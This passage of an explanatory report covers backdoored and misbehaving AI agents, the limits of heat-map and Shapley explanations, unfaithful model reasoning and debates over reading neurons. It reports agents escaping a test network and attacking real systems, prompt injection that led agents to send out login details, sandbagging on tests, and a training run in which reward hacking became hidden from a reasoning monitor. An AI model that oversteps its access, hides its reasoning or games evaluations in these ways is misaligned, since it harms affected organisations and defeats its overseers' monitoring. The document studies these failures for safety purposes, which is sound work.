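The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that backdoors are rare, since a well-made one would pass the tests that people normally run. Even after an agent did something harmful, its owner might assume it had made an ordinary mistake. On the other hand, criminals already succeed with fake downloads, which take much less skill, so few criminals may have had a reason to try anything subtler.

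### Harmful behaviour that nobody planted

Several serious incidents in 2026 involved agents with no known backdoor. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI models with some safeguards switched off broke out of their test network and into Hugging Face's production systems. Matsuoka writes that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days and that no human directed the individual steps. The models were trying to solve the evaluation's challenges.

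On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 evaluation runs. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left it on. In one case a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. No attacker had chosen a trigger in these runs. The models behaved this way because they were pursuing their task in a badly set up environment, and the next such environment may be different.

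An outsider can also make a clean agent misbehave through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. In a US government evaluation that Matsuoka cites, DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out login details in 37% of the relevant tests, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 agents. These tests measure how easily an agent follows a stranger's instructions, so the result is not evidence that DeepSeek planted a backdoor. However, a hijacked agent's log may look the same as a backdoored agent's log.

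Training can also leave a model with accidental weaknesses that work like triggers, as with the tennis ball that fooled an image classifier. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. An attacker who discovers such a weakness can use it much like a planted backdoor. Going back to the original model removes a backdoor that an attacker added to a copy after release, but it doesn't remove a weakness that arose in training, because the original has it too.

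A model may also behave differently during tests without having a planted trigger. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites research on sandbagging, in which researchers got language models to do badly on chosen tests while keeping their general abilities. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, its test results may not predict its behavior in real use, however many cases the test contains. The signs that distinguish the two can trigger the change in behavior, as a hidden phrase or date would in a model with a backdoor.

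## Do explanations of single decisions reveal hidden failures?

Because accuracy tests can miss both shortcuts and backdoors, developers often ask why a model made a particular decision. For a deep network, the answer is usually a post hoc explanation, most commonly feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For a picture, the scores form a heat map like the ones that highlighted the copyright tag in the horse pictures. Such explanations can confirm a suspected shortcut, but they are much less reliable at revealing an unexpected one. They also can't highlight a backdoor's trigger when the input is an ordinary one, because the trigger isn't there.

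### How the main methods work

A gradient saliency map measures how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. For the digit classifier, let $S(x)$ be the score for "seven" on picture $x$, and $x_j$ the brightness of pixel $j$. The pixel's value on the map is

$$E_j = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

The computer finds all 784 values in one pass, using the same calculus as in training, and shows the largest ones as the brightest spots.

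Gradients describe only tiny changes, which can be misleading. Suppose either of two pen strokes is enough to bring the score for "seven" to its maximum, and the picture contains both. A slight change to one stroke leaves the score where it was, so both strokes get a gradient of zero even though the network relies on them. A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline picture $\bar x$, often all black, and moving to the real picture in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

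$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - \bar x_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar x + \alpha (x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

LIME (2016) needs only the model's outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by hiding patches of a picture, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The formula's weights are the explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recall an early success in which LIME showed that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them.

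Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input's features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Let $N$ be the set of all $p$ features. For any subset $A$, let $v(A)$ be the model's average output when the features in $A$ keep their actual values and the others take values from reference data. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

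$$\phi_j = \sum_{A \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|A|!\,(p-|A|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(A\cup\{j\}) - v(A)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output from adding feature $j$ to the subset. The fraction weights each change so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose a loan model uses only income and repayment history. Its average approval score is 0.40. With this applicant's income alone, the average becomes 0.60. With the repayment history alone it becomes 0.70, and with both it is 0.80. Two features can join in only two orders, so each order counts for half:

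$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(0.60-0.40) + \tfrac12(0.80-0.70) = 0.15$$

$$\phi_{\text{history}} = \tfrac12(0.70-0.40) + \tfrac12(0.80-0.60) = 0.25$$

The two values add up to 0.40, the gap between this applicant's score and the average. With 30 features there are over a billion subsets, so SHAP, the standard software, usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

All these methods require the analyst to make choices that the model doesn't determine. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several, including what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, and which altered copies of the input to try. Two analysts who choose differently can get different explanations of the same decision without either making a mistake.

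### Do heat maps depend on the model?

An explanation of a network's decision should change if the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, which gradually destroyed everything the network had learned. They then compared the heat maps from before and after.

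When the team randomised the network's layers, plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random, but viewers could still make out the bird in the picture from the absolute values after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

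In the second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise zeros.

The team compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The two looked strikingly similar. People tend to find a heat map convincing when it outlines the object, but an edge detector can also outline the object without using a trained model.

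*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the first test's results depend on the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, maps for a trained and a random network may both outline it because there is nothing else to outline. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object and passed the modified test. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but someone looking at a map of a single-object picture still can't tell whether it is meaningful or just an outline.

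### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some of the training data, they gave one class an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background). They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other pictures into that class, and as normal if the figure stayed below 10% for every cue.

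When the team knew about the tag and tested pictures that contained it, the flawed networks' heat maps highlighted it. On the bone-age task, the maps' average similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. (As a rule of thumb, the team counted 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.) But the normal networks' maps also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, even though those networks didn't use it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would have had trouble telling whether the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the team knew about it.

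A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it. The team compared flawed and normal networks on such pictures and concluded that the maps showed no sign of the flaw. Their figures are a little less clear, because on the bone-age task the similarity between the maps was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. However, the differences didn't point to a tag, and a developer normally has only one network and so couldn't make this comparison.

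The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier. Each person rated whether they would recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Besides heat maps, the team tested TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept affects the output, and a method that lists the most influential training pictures. The table gives the median ratings.

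| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, with warning | Flawed model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who were not warned, those who saw an explanation were less enthusiastic about the flawed model than those who saw none, but their median rating was still neutral. Only people who received both a warning and a TCAV explanation tended to reject the model.

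Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three artificial cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They trained another classifier to distinguish the two groups using only their explanations, and tested it on 60 networks it had not seen. With heat maps from Integrated Gradients, it was 99% to 100% accurate on simple 3D shapes. It did almost as well on pictures from unrelated classes that had no cue, where the team could see nothing unusual in the maps. On 2D shapes, its overall accuracy was 72% to 83%.

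So a network's reliance on a cue can leave traces even in explanations of pictures without that cue. But to train the classifier for each cue, Cardozo's team needed 140 networks whose reliance on the cue was already known, so somebody had to know about the cue first. The pictures were also much simpler than X-rays.

The most recent challenge to heat maps concerns watermarks like the tag in the horse pictures. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so the networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it didn't help. In the third, no pictures had it. The networks trained under the first condition did use the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but fell to 0.79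 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

The team then compared five attribution methods, including the one that had highlighted the horse tag, with the same settings. All five highlighted the watermark whenever a test picture had one, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in how brightly the maps marked that area, while whether the network had learned it as a shortcut explained at most 3%.

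The maps may still be right about the networks that the watermark didn't help, because a network may need to process a watermark in order to ignore it and identify the animal. The networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark did affect their output. But a developer looking for shortcuts wants to know whether the network treats the watermark as evidence of a dog, and the maps hardly distinguished that case from the others. This criticism doesn't undermine the horse finding, because Lapuschkin's team also edited the tag out of a picture and saw the answer change.

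Newer methods try to get more from attributions than one map per picture. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a decision to particular regions of particular training pictures, and report that this exposed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heat maps missed. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every picture into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance over a whole dataset and uses statistical tests to compare different models' rankings. Pooling many pictures makes a consistent cue easier to notice, but only if those pictures contain it.

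### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better software can't fix every weakness of these methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved limits for any method that is both complete and linear, two properties usually considered strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline data, as in the loan example. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

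The theorem concerns questions about what the model would do if one feature changed by a limited amount. For instance, would a slightly higher income raise this applicant's score or lower it? A user looks at the attributions and picks an answer. The sensitivity and specificity of the user's method are its worst-case chances of being right, for models of one kind and of the other. Under two assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

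$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit, so no way of reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

Suppose two models score applicants on income alone, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and one applicant's income is 1. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's income, and keeps rising beyond it. Model B's score rises from 0 to 1.5 at an income of 0.75, then falls to 1 at the applicant's income and keeps falling. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at the applicant's income minus the score at the baseline, which is 1 for both models. The attribution therefore doesn't reveal that earning a little more would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B.

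The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously within a range around its actual value and that some of the baseline data lie outside that range. The second is that the type of model can behave in any given way near the input while being piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet the second assumption. Linear models don't, and these methods give the right answer for them.

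The theorem is a worst-case result, so training might in practice produce only networks on which attributions work well. It also doesn't show that SHAP calculates Shapley values incorrectly. The team tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, changing single features by up to 10% of their range and comparing how the networks responded with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, to which the theorem doesn't apply, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results are harder to interpret because the team tested one pixel at a time, while people usually look at whole bright regions.

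For specific questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. In their example, a user wants to know whether ten pixels where a watermark might appear affect the output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of the chosen size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the user has to know roughly where to look.

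*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility for very simple functions whose features are correlated, and suggests scoring groups of features together. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order, all at once. For example, a model that relies mostly on income may rely mostly on the debt-to-income ratio after retraining with a different random seed. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging the features' importance scores over at least 25 models gives a stable ranking, but it includes ties.

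Caraker's result is about a feature's overall importance and isn't evidence that SHAP misdescribes any one model. A bank that uses a single model can still ask what that model relied on. But if the bank tells a rejected applicant that income was the main reason, the applicant should know that the main reason might have been different with an equally accurate model trained on the same data.

### Why an explanation can be right and still miss a backdoor

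Even a perfect attribution method would have trouble revealing backdoors, because it explains a decision in terms of the input that produced it. If the backdoor's trigger isn't in that input, it may have played no part in the decision.

The digit classifier with a backdoor in the bottom right pixel is a simple example. In a clean picture of a seven, that pixel is black. If the baseline is also black, Integrated Gradients multiplies the pixel's average gradient by zero, so the pixel's score is zero. SHAP also gives it zero if the reference data are ordinary pictures, because swapping one black pixel for another changes nothing. Both scores are correct, since the network's answer didn't depend on that pixel, but they don't show what would happen if the pixel were bright.

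A plain gradient map might do better, because it measures how the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If the pixel has a large weight into an active neuron, the corner will stand out. But if the backdoor uses a neuron that stays at zero until the corner is bright enough, the gradient is zero as well.

*Neural Cleanse*, a paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues on detecting backdoors, notes that methods such as LIME help people understand a network's decisions on inputs they have tested, but that this is different from predicting its behaviour on untested inputs, such as those containing a backdoor's trigger.

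If someone has a triggered input, a heat map may highlight the trigger. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, describe an earlier defence called SentiNet that works this way, but note that it may be too late by the time a user encounters such an input. An attacker may also prepare for inspection, since research cited by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) showed that people can manipulate explanations to make them misleading.

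### Comparing heat maps for every possible answer

Clean inputs can still help to find a backdoor if the user explains every answer the network could have given, not only the one it gave. Huang and colleagues make a heat map for each possible class, showing which pixels would push the picture towards that class. For a German traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, that means 43 maps for each picture.

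If class 20 is the attacker's target, its maps should be unusual. The pixels that push a picture towards a normal class vary with the sign it shows, but the backdoor always responds to the same small area. Huang and colleagues therefore score each class on three properties of its maps: how little of the picture they highlight, how smooth the highlighted area is, and how similar the maps are for different pictures. They then use an anomaly index to measure how far each class's score is from the others, and treat a value above 2 as evidence of a backdoor.

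The method identified the right target class in all 20 backdoored versions of the traffic-sign classifier, which covered two trigger patterns, two positions and five sizes. Their anomaly indices were between 3.04 and 4.03, compared with 1.34 for a clean network. Wang's detector, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, included the right class in its answer in 13 of the 20 cases and took about ten times as long. With a faint trigger spread over the whole picture, the new method's index was only 2.24, just above the detection threshold.

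These results show that explanations of clean inputs can reveal a backdoor, but they don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. The paper gives results for only one clean network per task, and the clean digit classifier's index of 1.77 was close to the threshold. The team also weighted the three properties differently for the two tasks. In the example they analysed, two of the properties missed the backdoor when used alone, and the third flagged two untargeted classes along with the target. A user who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor would have trouble choosing the weights.

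The maps discard negative gradients, much like the Guided Backpropagation maps that barely changed when Adebayo's team randomised the network's weights. They may be poor explanations of single decisions and still be useful here, because the method only needs one class to look different from the rest. The method relies on the trigger occupying a fixed area of the picture, so it wouldn't transfer easily to a language model whose trigger is a date.

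### Can a language model's written reasoning be trusted?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read this text as an explanation of the answer. One advantage over a heat map is that the model can use this reasoning to produce the answer. But the answer can also depend on information in the prompt that the reasoning leaves out.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average,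 and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

A hint is similar to a trigger that is present, so these figures suggest that a backdoored model might not mention its trigger even when responding to it. When the trigger is absent, we should not expect the reasoning to mention it, just as we should not expect a heat map to highlight a black pixel.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that it didn't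 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were about 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from 11 to about 46. Someone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released. At the start, the model mentioned almost nine out of ten of its hacks, so its reasoning was useful to a monitor until training put pressure on it. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the silence. The effect may differ in other companies' models, since Cheng notes that Gemini models control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's do.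 Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, a policy that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out for its newest model.

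## How much of a network's internal working can be read?

A model's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced its answer, but that influence still has to pass through the activations from which the model computes the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out this computation from a network's weights and activations. In principle, this could reveal a backdoor that no test has set off, because the weights behind the hidden behaviour exist even when the trigger is absent. In autumn 2026, researchers disagreed sharply about how close they were to reading a large model this way.

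### Why single neurons looked unreadable

The obvious method is to collect the inputs that activate a single neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. This worked for many neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, but one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron when it concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand.

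The usual explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is only one possible cause of it. A reader's comment on that post suggests that a neuron may also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single concept the observer doesn't know. For example, a neuron that tracked entropy would respond both when a system got warmer and when two gases mixed, which would seem unrelated to someone who had never heard of entropy.

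A small example shows how superposition could work. Suppose two neurons have to store three concepts, and their activations can be negative as well as positive. Each concept gets its own pair of activations:

$$\text{dog} = (1,\ 0) \qquad \text{car} = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad \text{pizza} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The three pairs, drawn as arrows, point 120 degrees apart. A later neuron checks for a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adding the results. If the input contains only a dog, the activations are (1, 0), and the sum is 1 for dog and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. Later neurons that replace negative values with zero will therefore detect only the dog.

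If a dog and a car appear together, their pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87). The check then gives 0.5 for dog, 0.5 for car and −1 for pizza, so the network still detects the right two concepts, at half strength. If all three appear, their pairs cancel to (0, 0) and the network detects nothing. The scheme works only when few of the concepts are present at once, which is usually the case in text.

Someone who studied only the first neuron would see its activation rise for dogs and fall for cars and pizza, and would find no sensible description of what it represents. Larger networks have far more room for this kind of sharing, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a tiny network had to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

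### How a sparse autoencoder separates the concepts

If concepts share neurons, researchers have to separate them before they can read them. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the original network's activations as a combination of a few features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes it as essentially a two-layer network with a penalty that keeps most of its middle layer inactive.

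Let $x$ be the list of activations in one layer. The autoencoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each of its features, usually many more features than the layer has neurons. It multiplies each strength by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat x$. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

$$\underbrace{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} \;+\; \lambda\underbrace{\sum_i |f_i|}_{\text{sparsity penalty}} \qquad\text{where}\quad \hat x=\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

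The dog, car and pizza example shows why the loss needs both a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. "One dog and one car" and "two dogs, two cars and one pizza" both reproduce the activations (0.5, 0.87) exactly, because one dog, one car and one pizza add up to zero. The reconstruction error is zero for both, but the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions but less accurate reconstructions.

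In 2023 Anthropic applied the method to a small language model. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that the method split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person or another model has to look at the text that activates each feature and guess what it represents, because the autoencoder doesn't name the features.

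### What the features leave out

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder by replacing the model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features left out something that GPT-4 uses, so a person could read all 16 million and still not find it.

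A high score for the features doesn't prove that they describe what the model learned, either. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, the resulting features often scored about the same on the usual automatic measures as features from trained models. Some heat maps also looked similar for trained models and models with random weights.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested autoencoder features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and published disappointing results in March 2025. The team compared detectors built from the features with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The feature-based detectors did worse than the probes on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data, and the team gave work on autoencoders a lower priority.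 In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, described the team's wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure progress. The comparison with probes covers only one use of the features, however. A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it detects, so it can't find a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

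Reverse-engineering a network takes three steps, and each has unsolved problems. Researchers first divide the network into parts, but they don't agree on what the right parts are. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several, and any autoencoder divides up the activations rather than the calculation that produces them. Next, they describe what each part does. Text that activates a feature shows when the feature is active but not what effect it has, and a different collection of text may lead to a different description. Finally, they check the descriptions, but they usually have no network with known workings to check them against.

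### The claim that the neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata criticized the approach in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, was one of the researchers whose detailed study of InceptionV1's neurons had helped to motivate it. He argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study the neurons directly.

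He now thinks the cat and car neuron was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the essay. He also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit that appears to store a feature this way.

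Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99% to 100% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces networks to mix unrelated concepts, which would have made the smallest versions the hardest to read.

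His figures for language models are much higher than the early ones. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project that he had started rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure. In what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

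A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current language models compute two weighted sums of their inputs, $g$ and $u$, and combine them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\times u$$

The function SiLU is close to zero when $g$ is strongly negative and close to $g$ when $g$ is large, so $g$ works as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation $a$ has the same sign as $u$. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to a running total that all the layers share, so a positive activation adds $w$ and a negative one subtracts it. Cammarata counts the two signs separately because they can occur on quite different text.

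The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the analyst includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam-age technology. Cammarata warns against treating the number as precise. He says that for strong activations, closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, but that figure comes from relatively small samples.

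He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to perform related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

This explanation is plausible, but a person determined to connect two groups of inputs can usually find some link between them. A stronger test is to write down what a neuron does and then check whether the description predicts its behaviour on new text.

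### What the November tests found

Goodfire published tests of this kind on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

The team first asked how many of the neurons matter at any moment. They set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero each time the model processed text, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

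- A second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish such passages from random text.
- The team switched a neuron off and then put back activations simulated from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- An AI model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

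These results are much better evidence than a plausible description alone. The last test is especially persuasive because a wrong description would be unlikely to produce such text. But 95% accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the second model's predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be right.

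Like test accuracy, the 2.9% is an average, so the extra loss could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few unusual passages where the weak activations matter a lot.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on 28 November, tested whether the first result holds for other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the four model families without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. In the other three families, the number rose less, by a factor of between 1.4 and about 6.

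If each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description that took five seconds to read, a person would need more than 16 days to read the descriptions for a single token. A program can instead pick out the neurons with the most influence on a particular output, but most of the model's calculation would then remain unread.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's method had left one expert untouched, the one that the model uses for every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

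Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came to a conclusion closer to Cammarata's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. To do this they used the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The lens averages gradients over many positions in text to estimate how a change at a middle layer affects the output.

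One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, activates for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely (the program is called John the Ripper). An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still serve one purpose in one sentence and another in the next, so this figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one purpose. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the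 fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons also help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### What the critics say

Some researchers saw Cammarata's essay as a turning point. Others told MIT Technology Review, or wrote elsewhere, that he had claimed too much. *Media Monitor* summarises three of their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the team's account of its pragmatic turn, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models.

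Potts was responding to an essay that Cammarata himself calls a working hypothesis. Measurements in the November papers answer part of Potts's objection, but they were made only on open models.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles to which a person can assign a sensible function. Understanding a model's inner workings also requires knowing how those neurons combine to choose a word or carry out a plan. Hilton's figure is probably best read as a statement about how much work remains, since there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding.

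Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Older evidence suggests that they can matter a lot. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, combinations of activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reply that its architecture explains the result, but that would need to be tested.

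### Translating activations into sentences

A different approach doesn't require researchers to decide what a network's basic parts are. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) presents it as a way to turn activations directly into text, because researchers still have to interpret the output of tools such as sparse autoencoders.

The method uses two further copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of activations from one point in the text and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so it minimises the average of

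$$\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

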